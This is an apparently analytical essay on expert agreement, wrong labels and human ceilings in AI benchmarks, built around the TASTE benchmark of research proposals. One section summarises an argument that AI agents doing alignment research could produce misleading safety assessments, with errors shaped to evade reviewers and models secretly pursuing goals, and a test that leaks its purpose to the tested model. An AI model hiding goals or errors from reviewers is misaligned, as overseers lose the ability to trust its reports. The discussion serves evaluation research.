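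Competence matters even more to the argument than independence does. Let d be the share of pairs on which two raters disagree, and let p be their average accuracy. Exactly one of them is right on each disputed pair, so both are right on a share p − d/2 of all pairs, and the agreed answers are right with probability

(p − d/2) / (1 − d)

The probability that an agreed answer is right exceeds p, the accuracy of each rater, whenever p is above one half and the raters sometimes disagree. This holds however much their errors overlap, so agreement between such raters is always some evidence for their answer. Whether that evidence is strong or very weak depends on how independent their errors are.

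If raters are wrong more often than not, the inequality reverses, and their agreed answers are less accurate than their individual ones. Experienced researchers may well do worse than chance on particular kinds of item, such as proposals with a flaw that few people in the field would notice, though nobody expects this across a whole benchmark. To find out whether it happens, evaluators need some items whose true answers they can learn without relying on agreement.

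### Shared errors

The least plausible premise is that raters judge independently. Researchers in one field share much of their training and reading, and may talk to each other before they answer. The table shows four invented situations in which two raters agree on 79% of pairs.

| What produces the agreement | Accuracy of each rater | Agreed answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Two accurate raters judge independently | 88% | 98% |
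| A fifth of the pairs mislead most raters | 76% | 83% |
| One rater copies the other on half of the pairs | 70% | 75% |
| Both raters pick the more polished proposal on half of the pairs | 55% | 56% |

In the row about misleading pairs, the raters are right 90% of the time on ordinary pairs and 20% of the time on misleading ones. They judge every pair separately, but their mistakes are concentrated on the same pairs. They agree on 68% of the misleading pairs, and about 94% of the answers they agree on are wrong.

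In the row about copying, each rater would be right 70% of the time when judging alone, and without copying they would agree on 58% of pairs. Copying raises agreement to 79% without making either rater more accurate. It also lowers the share of agreed answers that are right from 84% to 75%.

In the last row, the same two raters share a bias. On half of the pairs, both pick the better-written proposal, which is the better project in only 40% of those pairs. Their agreement rate rises from 58% to 79%, while their accuracy falls from 70% to 55%. An evaluator who saw only the agreement rate and applied the inversion would conclude that accuracy had risen to 88%.

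More data of the same kind would not help, because the agreement rate is one number and it depends on two unknowns. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of two equally accurate raters, then

a = p² + (1 − p)² + 2ρp(1 − p)

An agreement rate of 77% could come from raters who are right 87% of the time and make independent errors (ρ = 0), or from raters who are right 70% of the time and whose errors have a correlation of 0.45. It could also come from raters who do no better than chance, if the correlation is 0.54.

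A larger panel would not remove the bias either. The majority would still be right 40% of the time on the half of the pairs where everyone follows polish. Its accuracy on the other half would approach 100%, as Condorcet's theorem predicts, so its overall accuracy could never exceed 70%.

The three-rater method can not only miss a shared bias but also rank the biased raters above an unbiased one. Suppose the biased pair is joined by a third rater who ignores polish and is right 80% of the time. This rater agrees with each of the others on only 53% of pairs, while they agree with each other on 79%. The equation then gives an estimated accuracy of 54% for the unbiased rater and 88% for each biased rater. With four or more raters, a statistician can test whether one accuracy per rater explains all the agreement rates, and a bias shared by some of the raters may show up as a poor fit. The test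 is unlikely to detect a bias that the entire panel shares.

A benchmark built on such labels would rank models badly. If its gold labels were one biased rater's answers, a model that always picked the better proposal would score 55%, while a model that always picked the better-written one would score 75%, assuming polish was unrelated to the rater's answers on the other half of the pairs.

### When a whole field judges badly

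Bowkis and colleagues argue that errors shared by human judges could have severe consequences in AI safety. They consider a plan in which AI agents gradually take over alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. The agents and human researchers would produce an overall safety assessment of each new system, estimating the probability that it is secretly pursuing a goal of its own. Bowkis and colleagues claim that this assessment could look convincing and be badly wrong even if none of the agents tried to sabotage it.

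Researchers cannot safely test a powerful system where it could do serious harm, so they study substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models. Somebody then has to judge how much those results reveal about the system's behaviour in use. Bowkis and colleagues think people are systematically bad at many such judgements, and they cite the history of science, including physicists' long acceptance of the aether.

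Science has progressed anyway because later experiments exposed earlier mistakes. This works well in physics but less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify. With a powerful AI system, the correction might come too late.

Training an agent on human approval could make its errors harder to find. The agent learns to avoid the mistakes that reviewers catch, so the remaining mistakes are increasingly ones that reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers do not look for them. For example, Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for secret goals and gives the file a name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested.

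Correct research can also mislead if people combine it badly. In an example from the paper, ten studies each provide evidence that a system is safe, but all ten depend on the same theory of how AI agents behave. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each result is three times as likely if the system is safe as if it is unsafe, and that the reader starts at even odds. Ten independent results would leave a risk of about 1 in 59,000 that the system is unsafe. If the reader still thinks there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, and the results are worthless in that case, the risk is about 1 in 20.

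Bowkis and colleagues list three sources of such correlation: agents with the same training, human reviewers with the same biases, and research that relies on the same methods and assumptions. They add that a group of studies can depend on one another even when no two are correlated, so comparing them in pairs is not enough. Comparing raters in pairs is not enough for the same reason.

Their evidence that human judgement is flawed supports a weaker conclusion than the one they draw. The aether shows that a whole field can be wrong, but it was chosen as an example because the field was wrong, so it is little evidence of how often this happens. By contrast, *Can we safely automate alignment research* cites humanity's good record of evaluating normal science, and counts much empirical alignment research as normal science. That record includes the corrections that later experiments made possible,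 so the two positions are closer than they look. They differ mainly over how much alignment research can be corrected in the same way before a mistake does serious damage.

Another objection, made in an online discussion, was that people will know some AI-written research is unreliable, even if they cannot tell which parts, and will discount all of it. The main harm would then be wasted work rather than false confidence. This is a good reply but an incomplete one, because readers have to know roughly how much to discount, and agreement among reviewers who share a bias would lead them to discount too little. In a benchmark, discounting every label equally also leaves the ranking of models unchanged, so the model that prefers polish still ranks ahead.

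An engineer who tests physical AI systems objected that part of the problem is less fuzzy than the paper suggests. Testers can list the situations that matter and measure whether a system behaved acceptably in each, which replaces one large judgement with many smaller checks. The engineer conceded that this does not show whether the list is complete or whether the tests are relevant to alignment.

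Bowkis and colleagues also doubt that better panels would be enough. They recommend choosing judges carefully and structuring their discussions, but expect the limits of human judgement to restrict how much either can help. Breaking a question into smaller ones should help if the smaller ones are easier. Experts will still disagree about some of them, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately misbehaving model shows about a different system.

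They therefore want researchers to test their methods on tasks with known answers. One option is to use questions that an expert can judge easily and a non-expert cannot, with the expert's answer as ground truth. This can show whether a method helps non-experts, but it cannot reveal an error that the experts share. The other option is completed research that the AI model has not seen, whose results provide the answers. Such projects can expose shared errors, at least on questions that the results settled.

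### What disagreement rules out

*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) describes a method that requires no assumption about whether raters are independent. Every disagreement limits how accurate the raters can be. Given how often each rater chose each answer on a test, the method works out which accuracies each possible answer key would allow. If a correct key exists but no possible key allows all the raters to reach a required standard, at least one of them must have fallen short.

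The paper's example comes from MT-Bench, a benchmark in which judges compare two chatbots' responses and may declare a tie. On 25 comparisons, the benchmark's creators, voting as a panel, preferred model A 5 times and model B 10 times, with 10 ties. The language model GPT-4 preferred A 4 times and B 18 times, with 3 ties. Corrada-Emmanuel reports that no answer key would make both judges more than 46% accurate on all three kinds of comparison.

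That figure is too low. The table shows a possible answer key in which A wins 6 comparisons, B wins 15 and 4 are ties, along with the most comparisons each judge could have got right.

| | A is better | B is better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons in the key | 6 | 15 | 4 |
| Authors, correct at most | 5 | 10 | 4 |
| GPT-4, correct at most | 4 | 15 | 3 |

Both judges could be at least two-thirds accurate on every kind of comparison. They could not both exceed two-thirds on every kind, because the key could then contain at most 5 wins for A, 14 wins for B and 4 ties, a total of 23 comparisons instead of 25. The correct threshold for these counts is therefore about 67%. This mistake in the example does not affect the principle.

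Corrada-Emmanuel proposes that anyone who builds an answer key from disagreeing experts should report how accurate those experts could be, given their disagreements. Human experts on MT-Bench agree about 80% of the time. Two experts who agree that often can average at most 90% accuracy, by the bound of (1 + a)/2 given earlier. For the two agreement rates from *TASTE*, the maximum is 76.5% at 53% agreement and 88.5% at 77%.

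Reporting these limits next to the two-rater formula's estimates would show how optimistic the formula can be. At 77% agreement, the formula, which assumes independence, gives an accuracy of 87%, less than two percentage points below the highest logically possible value.

The proposal is easy to adopt because it uses only counts that benchmark builders already have. But Corrada-Emmanuel acknowledges that it can never detect raters who agree on a wrong answer. If the two MT-Bench judges had given identical answers to all 25 comparisons, the method could not have ruled out anything from both being right every time to both being wrong every time.

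## Why disagreement weakens a benchmark

Items on which experts agree are more likely to have correct labels, and they also make it easier to tell good models from poor ones. Wrong labels bring the scores of good and poor models closer together, so a benchmark with many such labels needs far more items to separate them. This matters even to evaluators who only want to rank models.

### How wrong labels shrink the gap

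Suppose one proposal in every pair really is better. Let a now stand for a model's true accuracy, the share of pairs on which it picks the better proposal, and let l be the share of gold labels that are correct. If the model's errors are independent of the errors in the labels, both are right on a share a·l of the pairs and both are wrong on a share (1 − a)(1 − l). As with two raters, the model and the label match in either case, so the model's measured accuracy is

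a·l + (1 − a)(1 − l)

A perfect model scores only l, while a model that guesses scores 50% however good the labels are. Subtracting one model's measured accuracy from another's gives

measured gap = (2l − 1) × true gap

The table applies this to two models with true accuracies of 90% and 60%. The label accuracies of 87% and 62% come from the two-rater formula, given agreement rates of 77% and 53%. The last column shows roughly how many pairs both models must judge for an 80% chance of a statistically significant difference at the 5% level, assuming the two models make their mistakes independently.

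| Labels that are correct | Score of the 90% model | Score of the 60% model | Measured gap | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90.0% | 60.0% | 30 points | 30 |
| 87% | 79.6% | 57.4% | 22 points | 60 |
| 62% | 59.6% | 52.4% | 7 points | 630 |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 points | No number is enough |

Random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of pairs, so a gap one third as large takes about nine times as many pairs to detect (between nine and eleven times here, depending on how exact the calculation is). A builder with 1,000 pairs and labels that are 62% correct could discard 850 of them and have a better test, provided that the labels on the other 150 were 87% correct. At these accuracies, filtering improves the test as long as it discards fewer than about nine pairs in ten.

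A raw score also means little without an estimate of l. Under the formula, a model that scores 60% has a true accuracy of about 92% if 62% of the labels are correct, but only about 64% if 87% are correct.

Filters that raise agreement by less can easily lose more statistical power than they gain. Under the two-rater formula, (2l − 1)² equals twice the agreement rate minus one, so a builder can check this from agreement rates alone. Baig and colleagues filtered pairs of *TASTE* proposals written for different prompts, keeping only pairs whose scores from the rater were at least two points apart. Agreement with other researchers rose from 64% to 79%, but the number of usable comparisons fell from 830 to 135. Each remaining comparison was worth about twice as much (0.58 against 0.28), but there were only a sixth as many, so the filter gave up roughly two thirds of the statistical power. The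 real loss was probably smaller, because the 830 comparisons reused the same proposals and so contained less information than 830 independent ones would. Still, the better reason to use that filter is that it makes the labels more trustworthy.

Benchmark builders could also keep every item and give more weight to those with reliable labels, which makes better use of the data than discarding the rest. But they would need to know how reliable each label is, and a single rater's stated confidence is only a rough guide.

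Another way to improve labels is to ask several raters about each item and take a majority vote. But Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved in *Don't Label Twice* that if the number of labels is fixed and the aim is to find the better of two classifiers (models that sort items into two categories), it is better to label more items once each. The formula gives the same result. If each rater is right 62% of the time, a majority of three is right 68% of the time, which makes an item worth 2.2 times as much but takes three times as many labels. However, a benchmark with one label per item has no agreement rate, so its builders could not tell whether their labels were 62% or 87% correct.

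### What the calculation leaves out

The most doubtful assumption is that a model's errors are independent of errors in the labels. *TASTE* and similar benchmarks take their labels from people. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) reports that human labelling errors are correlated with the text being labelled, so a model can learn them in training. Such a model gets credit for repeating the labellers' mistakes and scores higher than the formula predicts.

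Wrong labels can change which model comes out ahead. If labels were right more than half the time and their errors were independent, the errors would shrink the gap between two models but reverse it only by chance in a small sample. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) compared image classifiers on original and corrected labels and found reversals. More flexible and recent models tended to lead on the original labels but were no longer reliably better than simpler models on the corrected ones. The result depended on how much of the test set had been mislabelled.

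The calculation also assumes that a filter changes only the labels. But experts probably agree more on easy items, which may also be easier for models. If the two models in the table had true accuracies of 97% and 90% on the pairs that passed the filter, the measured gap would be about 5 points, down from 7 before filtering.

Finally, l has a clear meaning only if each pair has a correct answer. When raters disagree because they value novelty differently, l is the share of labels that match the evaluator's own weighting, and a model can lose points simply for using a different one.

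### A test on chest X-rays

In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) avoid the last problem by defining the correct answer as the majority answer of a panel of experts. They also assume that a new expert with similar training picks the majority answer with a probability equal to the share of the panel that picked it, and that the answer to one item doesn't influence the answer to another.

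When a benchmark treats the majority answer as correct, an expert's expected accuracy on an item equals the share of experts who give that answer. If three in five experts say that an X-ray shows an enlarged heart, another expert will match them 60% of the time. On 100 such items, an expert has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of scoring 80% or more. If nine in ten experts agreed on each item instead, an expert would almost certainly score that high.

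The doubtful assumption is that the panel's split matches the split among all experts. A panel of five always has a majority of at least three, even if the profession is evenly divided. If every radiologist answered by tossing a coin, the average majority would be 69% of the panel, but a new radiologist would match the majority answer only half the time. The assumption therefore needs to be checked against answers from experts outside the panel.

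CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays from Stanford, allows this check. Five radiologists independently labelled 500 test images for several possible findings, and three others took the test as a model would. When the five labellers were unanimous, the other three matched them 95% of the time on average. When the labellers split three to two, the other three matched the majority 63% of the time. These results are close to the 100% and 60% that the theory predicts, although the 95% shows that other radiologists sometimes disagree with a unanimous panel of five.

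Elangovan and colleagues also tested four models. Their most striking example is "support devices", the task of spotting equipment such as tubes or a pacemaker in the image. The table includes F1, which combines the share of reported findings that are correct with the share of real findings that the reader found.

| | All five labellers agreed | Labellers split three to two |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 345 | 50 |
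| Accuracy: radiologists | 98% | 67% |
| Accuracy: Gemini 3 | 72% | 62% |
| Accuracy: GPT-5.1 | 72% | 60% |
| F1: radiologists | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| F1: Gemini 3 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| F1: GPT-5.1 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

The models were far behind the radiologists on the unanimous images but slightly ahead in F1 on the 50 split ones. Someone who saw only the split images might conclude that the models were as good as radiologists.

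However, the models' higher F1 did not come from detecting devices better. Under the majority labels, 58% of the split images contained a device, so a program that reported a device in every image would have an F1 of 0.73, which also beats the radiologists. The radiologists were 5 to 7 points more accurate than the models, although with only 50 images a difference of that size could easily be luck. The result supports the paper's main claim, that contested items can hide a large difference in skill, better than it supports the statement that models outperformed radiologists on them.

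Earlier studies had claimed expert-level performance on CheXpert, with an F1 of 0.60 for a model and 0.62 for radiologists. Elangovan and colleagues think that overall figures like these hide a larger gap on the images where radiologists agree. For enlarged hearts, Gemini 3's F1 was only 0.02 below the radiologists' across all images, but 0.35 below on the unanimous ones. The 0.35 gap is uncertain because only about six of the 162 unanimous images showed an enlarged heart. The accuracy gap was 7 points on the unanimous images and 3 on the split ones.

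The paper also analyses results on a larger dataset, MNLI, which tests whether models can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On one version, the accuracy of four language models ranged from 69% to 89% on 5,759 unanimous items. On 1,599 items where three of the five labellers had chosen the majority answer, it ranged from 50% to 61%. The spread fell from 20 percentage points to 11, but the four models finished in the same order. Elangovan and colleagues call comparisons on highly contested items unreliable, which is fair for 50 X-rays. With more than a thousand items, contested labels made the comparison weaker but still useful, as one would expect from the attenuation formula.

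### The human ceiling

The human ceiling is an estimate of the score that expert raters would get on a benchmark if evaluators scored them the same way they score a model. Without it, nobody can tell whether a model that scores 60% is doing badly or about as well as an expert.

When each gold label comes from a single rater, the ceiling is the rate at which other experts agree with that rater, estimated at 77% for *TASTE*. The name "ceiling" is slightly misleading, because a model that judged better than the experts could score above it. If the experts and the labels are both right 87% of the time, as the two-rater formula implies, a judge who was always right would score 87%.

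If the ceiling is close to 50%, a model can reach it by guessing. Suppose experts score 53% on a benchmark of 100 pairs. A model that guesses at random will equal or beat them about 31% of the time. If experts score 77% instead, the chance is less than one in a million. A claim that a model has "matched human experts" therefore means very little on its own, and the ceiling should always appear next to it.

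Elangovan and colleagues argue that a model can outscore experts on contested items by luck. They discuss a study by Richie and colleagues in which models reached an F1 of 67% and humans 57% on data with low agreement. They find such results unsurprising because when 60% of experts back the majority answer, the expected accuracy of any classifier is about 60%, and scores between 50% and 70% are common on 100 items.

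The reply goes too far, because the paper's theory describes how individual experts behave and doesn't rule out a model that predicts the majority more often than one expert does. A model that always predicted the majority would score 100%, even on items that split the panel three to two. A model might partly achieve this because training on many people's judgements can average out their individual quirks. In a possible example from the paper's own data, Mistral Large scored 64% on 1,507 contested items from SNLI, another test of whether one sentence follows from another. The theory predicts 60% for a human, and with so many items, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. But SNLI has been public since 2015, so the model may have seen the answers in training.

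### Agreement between experts as a yardstick for graders

Agreement between experts is also a useful standard for automated graders, which are models that judge other models' work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI benchmark based on real work from 44 occupations, such as legal documents and engineering designs. Professionals from the relevant occupation compare pieces of work without being told whether a person or a model produced each one. Each comparison takes them over an hour on average, so the team also trained a grader based on GPT-5 to imitate them.

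The grader agreed with the human experts 65.7% of the time. Two experts agreed with each other only 70.8% of the time, so a grader as good as a typical expert would not have done much better than 71%.

The 5-point difference understates how much worse the grader is than the experts, because the experts' disagreement with each other shrinks it. If the errors were independent, 70.8% agreement would mean that each expert was right about 82% of the time, and the grader's 65.7% would mean that it was right about 74% of the time, a gap of 8 points. These estimates are rough because experts could also declare a tie, and a tie on one side against a preference on the other counts as half an agreement.

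Both agreement rates were highest for weaker models. Patwardhan and colleagues explain that weak work is easier to tell apart from a professional's and wins less often. Some of the extra agreement could be chance, since raters agree by luck more often when most scores are the same. They don't correct for this, because they consider the usual statistics for doing so (Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha) less suitable for ordered scores (loss, tie, win), although alpha has a version for ordered scores.

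The average also doesn't show that the grader agreed less with experts on work by OpenAI's more capable models. OpenAI would presumably want to use the grader for comparisons involving these models. Patwardhan and colleagues link the lower agreement to evidence that models often favour their own output. They do not regard the grader as a full substitute for experts and still recommend human comparison as the main method.

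### When the task itself is contested

One objection is that a low ceiling sometimes reflects the task itself. If experienced researchers agree on barely more than half of all pairs of proposals, a benchmark with a ceiling of 53% describes the task accurately. Removing contested pairs until the ceiling reaches 77% makes the benchmark a better measuring instrument, but for an easier task than the one a funder faces.

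Evaluators should check how carefully the raters worked before accepting a low ceiling as a fact about the task. In the *TASTE* post by Baig and colleagues, researchers had 90 minutes to read fifteen proposals and 60 minutes to discuss them, or ten minutes per proposal. A commenter on the post doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. More time might well have raised agreement, for instance by preventing misreadings, but it would probably not have removed the disagreement. The professionals in *GDPval* spent over an hour on each comparison and still disagreed almost 30% of the time, although their work was very different.

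Evaluators can keep contested items in a benchmark and report scores separately by level of agreement. They can then compare models on the high-agreement items and use the contested items to see how much of the task experts have not settled. Whenever experts score poorly overall, Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting scores this way, along with the number of items and the number of labels per item at each level. For tasks with two possible answers, they also advise against judging a model by its overall score alone if that score is below 80%. This threshold is somewhat arbitrary, since what a score can show also depends on the number of items, but every result on *TASTE*, including the human ceiling, falls below it.

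Baig and colleagues reported results this way for two models. On the 63 pairs where most comparisons with other researchers supported the gold label, Fable 5 matched the label 64% of the time and Kimi K3 57%. On the 16 pairs where most went against it, both models matched it 56% of the time. One would expect a gap only on the agreed pairs, as happened here, but the evidence is very weak because the margin of error is about 12 points either way on the 63 pairs and 24 points on the 16. The contested score is also hard to interpret. If the raters are equally good, a label that most other researchers reject is probably wrong, so a better judge of proposals should score lower on those pairs.

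Reporting results by level of agreement therefore requires a large benchmark with several labels per item, which conflicts with Dorner and Hardt's advice to label as many items as possible once each. A reasonable compromise is to have several experts label a random sample of the items and one expert label the rest. The sample can be used to estimate the ceiling and compare the models at each level of agreement, and the single labels provide the additional items needed to rank the models.

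## How agreement can be raised: the TASTE benchmark of research proposals

Benchmark builders can raise agreement among experts by helping them judge better, or by collecting many judgements and discarding those that look unreliable. Baig and colleagues did both for *TASTE*. They let raters discuss their disagreements, then kept only confident judgements with a clear winner. Agreement with other researchers rose from 53% to 77%, but neither step alone raised it much.

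### The proposals

Baig and colleagues started from 93 proposals that full-time researchers had written for Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 turned each proposal into a question that might have prompted it, such as the complaint about prompt-injection defences. The team added questions of its own and dropped any that were vague or gave away the original idea, which left 45 prompts.

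Opus 4.6 then wrote 80 new proposals for each question. After several rounds of automated selection, three remained for each, or 135 in total. An AI agent made the final choice, with some human advice on variety, and favoured proposals that resembled the human-written ones. Baig and colleagues believe that this raised quality but somewhat reduced novelty. The selection may also have made the raters' job harder, because three proposals that passed it are likely to be closer in quality than three picked at random.

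### The judgements

Ten AI safety researchers from the MATS research fellowship and the Constellation research centre judged the proposals. They had between six months and four years of experience in the field.

Four raters read each prompt's three proposals. Working alone at first, they gave each proposal an overall score from 1 (a typical idea from a language model) to 5 (an idea worthy of a full-time alignment researcher). Each rater also gave one confidence level per prompt, either weak, medium or strong. The instructions encouraged raters to mark close proposals as equal, because the team preferred a few reliable preferences to many forced ones.

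The four raters, here called Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev, then split into two pairs. Ana and Ben spent about twelve minutes on each prompt discussing their disagreements, and each then revised their own scores. They did not have to reach a consensus. Carla and Dev did the same separately.

Carla and Dev can serve as a check on Ana because the pairs never met. They are held-out raters, meaning their judgements play no part in Ana's label. If Ana simply gave in to Ben, she would agree more with Ben, but we would not expect her to agree more with Carla.

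### What discussion and confidence changed

The table shows how often held-out raters shared a rater's preference, by the rater's stated confidence before and after discussion. The numbers in brackets are how many comparisons each rate is based on. The counts for different prompts are large only because the same 135 proposals can form thousands of pairs.

| Proposals compared | Before: weak | Before: medium | Before: strong | After: weak | After: medium | After: strong |
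|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt, scores at least 1 point apart | 56% (109) | 49% (149) | 59% (70) | 46% (91) | 42% (136) | 68% (58) |
| Same prompt, at least 2 points apart | 53% (33) | 50% (52) | 46% (26) | 52% (20) | 45% (47) | 83% (18) |
| Different prompts, at least 1 point apart | 49% (5,400) | 51% (3,120) | 54% (1,072) | 49% (4,517) | 51% (3,164) | 64% (830) |
| Different prompts, at least 2 points apart | 48% (1,683) | 52% (1,137) | 59% (270) | 48% (1,168) | 56% (998) | 79% (135) |

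Discussion alone did not raise agreement. For proposals written for the same prompt, held-out raters shared 53% of all preferences before discussion and 49% afterwards, a drop within sampling error. At medium confidence, agreement fell from 49% to 42%.

Raters' confidence alone was also a weak guide to agreement. Before discussion, agreement was 59% for preferences held with strong confidence and 56% for those held with weak confidence.

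Baig and colleagues report that discussion and confidence filtering together raised agreement from 53% to 68%. The first figure covers all preferences before discussion, and the second covers only the most confident fifth afterwards. Among strong-confidence preferences alone, agreement rose from 59% to 68%, but the samples are so small that this difference has a margin of error of about 17 points either way.

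Discussion might help only because each rater takes a second opinion into account, in which case averaging the two partners' solo scores should work as well. When Baig and colleagues tried this with the raters who had been confident before discussion, agreement was 57% on 44 preferences, no better than without averaging. They conclude that discussion adds something the solo scores do not contain. This is plausible, but the 11-point difference between 57% and 68% could easily be due to chance.

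The effect was much larger when preferences were clear. If a confident rater scored two proposals for the same prompt at least two points apart, held-out raters agreed 46% of the time before discussion and 83% afterwards. The samples are tiny, with 26 and 18 preferences, but chance would rarely produce such a large difference between any two given samples. Perhaps a confident rater who has misread a proposal gives it an extreme score, then corrects it when a partner points out the mistake. The remaining extreme scores are those that raters kept after at least one challenge.

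### Three filters and 92 pairs

To build the benchmark, Baig and colleagues took each rater's revised scores and formed every possible pair of proposals, including pairs from different prompts. They then applied three filters:

1. The rater had strong confidence in both judgements after discussion.
2. The rater's overall scores for the two proposals differed by at least 2 points.
3. Neither proposal appeared in more than ten pairs.

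Each pair's gold label comes from the preference of one rater, called the anchor rater for that pair. The filters for confidence and score gap left 166 pairs, and the limit on appearances cut these to 92. In 18 of the 92, both proposals answer the same prompt.

The limit was necessary because one unusual score can produce dozens of pairs. About 72% of all scores were a 2 or a 3. If Ana gives one proposal a 5 and thirty others a 2 or a 3, her 5 creates thirty pairs, and if she was wrong about that proposal, many of the thirty labels may be wrong. Among the 166 pairs, four proposals appeared in 21, 21, 36 and 40 pairs. The team dropped the four pairs that contained two of these proposals, then kept ten pairs for each proposal. Adding the 52 pairs that contained none of these proposals gave a total of 92.

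Limiting how often each proposal appears does not stop one rater from supplying a large share of the labels. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 gold labels, three researchers (including that one) supplied 79, and four supplied none. A model whose choices matched the first researcher's would have a considerable advantage. A limit of 14 labels per rater would have spread the labels more evenly but left only 55 pairs.

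### Testing rules on the data that suggested them

One of the authors said in an online discussion that *TASTE* is small and that most of its immediate impact would come from sharing the method. It therefore matters whether the same rules would work for another team.

Baig and colleagues judged their filters by agreement rates in the same dataset that they filtered. This tends to exaggerate the benefit, because the highest rate in a table of small samples is usually partly due to luck. Chance can also push a rate down, as the 42% agreement at medium confidence suggests. As shown earlier, two equally accurate raters with independent errors cannot agree on fewer than half of all pairs in the long run, so most of the 8-point shortfall from 50% is probably noise. That cell had 136 preferences. The cell with 68% agreement had fewer than half as many, so its rate is subject to even more noise.

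Luck alone is unlikely to explain the 68% rate. If the true rate in all six cells of the table's top row were 50%, and every preference were independent, at least one cell would reach 68% less than 1% of the time.

But the preferences are not independent, because each researcher contributed many of them. Baig and colleagues also broke the results down by researcher. All seven who gave strong-confidence preferences after discussion had higher agreement on those than on their solo preferences, though four of them gave no more than four such preferences. The researcher who gave 30 of the 58 improved only from 59% to 62%, while the other six reached 75% on their combined 28. The researcher who improved least also supplied 38 of the benchmark's labels.

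A proper test would fix the rules in advance and apply them to new proposals and new raters. Baig and colleagues collected judgements on 24 more prompts, starting from published papers and using only four of the ten researchers. Agreement was much lower, so they judged the data to be of lower quality and left this batch out of the benchmark. They may be right, but low agreement could also mean that the method transfers poorly. If a team sets aside a batch because its raters disagreed, the agreement rate in the remaining data is higher than another team should expect to get.

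The filters for confidence and score gap are still sensible. A builder who copies them should expect some improvement, probably smaller than the published one, and should set aside some judgements to measure it.

### How firm is the 77% ceiling?

Estimating the ceiling requires other researchers' preferences on the same pairs. But in most *TASTE* pairs, the two proposals come from different prompts, and often no held-out researcher had rated both, so Baig and colleagues built the comparison from two people's scores.

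Suppose Ana gave proposal X a 4 and proposal Y a 2. The method randomly picks one of the two researchers who rated X but did not discuss it with her, and does the same for Y. The comparison agrees with Ana's label if these researchers gave X a 3 and Y a 2, and disagrees if they gave X a 2 and Y a 3. If both gave a 3, the comparison is a tie and is not counted. Seven of the 92 pairs produced only ties, so the 77% is based on the other 85.

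The estimate may be too low because the method mixes scores from different researchers, and one researcher's 3 can be another's 4. The held-out researchers could also have any level of confidence, while the anchor rater had to be strongly confident. Agreement was 83% when Baig and colleagues used only pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals, but there were just 50 such pairs.

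The ceiling may also be too high. Dropping ties favours the researchers, because a model has to answer every pair. If the seven tied pairs counted as half right, the ceiling would be 75%. The four most common proposals have a larger effect. Agreement is only about 70% on the 52 pairs without them, which implies that held-out researchers matched between 85% and 90% of the labels on the other pairs. Much of the ceiling therefore comes from a few proposals that nearly everyone rated high or low.

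The choice of which ten pairs to keep for each of those four proposals was also arbitrary. When Baig and colleagues chose the pairs at random instead, the ceiling varied from 70% to 82%, with a median of 77%. Sampling error would add about 9 points either way even if the 85 pairs were independent. It is safer to treat the ceiling as a range from 70% to the mid-80s.

### How the models scored

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models released between October 2025 and July 2026. For each pair of proposals, a model gave the probability that the anchor rater had scored one higher than the other. The team averaged these probabilities over both orders of the proposals and over versions with and without the original question, then took the proposal more likely to have scored higher as the model's choice.

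Scores ranged from 41% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to 60% for Fable 5, with a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Even the top score is weak evidence of skill, because the best of 19 models guessing independently would reach 60% about half the time.

There is better evidence that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. Its score rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at the maximum, and from 46% to 58% when it had to rate one proposal at a time. It was the only model that improved with effort in both formats.

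The table shows five of the models. The last three columns come from the version in which models predicted the anchor rater's preference.

| | All pairs: predicting the rater | All pairs: own view | Different prompts, question shown | Same prompt, question shown | Same prompt, question hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 60% | 60% | 69% | 31% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 59% | 60% | 66% | 33% | 53% |
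| Opus 5 | 51% | 62% | 52% | 22% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 47% | 49% | 28% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 45% | 47% | 22% | 56% |

Held-out researchers matched 76% of the labels on pairs from different prompts and 82% on pairs from the same prompt. Most of the 19 models did much worse on pairs from the same prompt, often scoring well below chance. There were only 18 such pairs, so a low score from one model would mean little, but a drop across most of the models is stronger evidence.

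Baig and colleagues found a likely cause in the models' written justifications. On pairs from the same prompt, 42% of the justifications rested mainly on how well each proposal answered the question, compared with 5% on other pairs. The models had the same instructions as the raters, which were to ignore this. Hiding the question raised the scores of five leading models on same-prompt pairs by 17 points on average.

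But hiding the question raised those five models' scores only to about 47%, close to guessing. The bias explains why they scored below chance, but some other weakness must have kept them from beating chance once it was removed. Hiding the question also lowered Fable 5's score on the other pairs from 69% to 61%. Baig and colleagues cite the 69% as a reason to think future models could close the gap with researchers, but it is the better of two results on the same 74 pairs.

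The 17-point gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is probably real across the whole benchmark. On the 52 pairs without the four most common proposals, the gap shrinks to about 8 points (62% against 70%). With so few pairs, Fable 5 could be as good as the researchers on them.

Reversing the order of the proposals also changed some models' answers. The average change in probability was up to 25 points, depending on the model, and models that were more sensitive to the order tended to score lower.

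### Predicting a person or judging a proposal

The main scores come from asking a model to predict one researcher's preference. The prompt included the rating instructions but none of that researcher's earlier judgements, so the model had little to base a prediction about that person on. Baig and colleagues also asked the models to judge for themselves which proposal was better. With this question, Opus 5's score rose from 51% to 62%, slightly above Fable 5's 60%, while Sonnet 5's fell from 52% to 46%.

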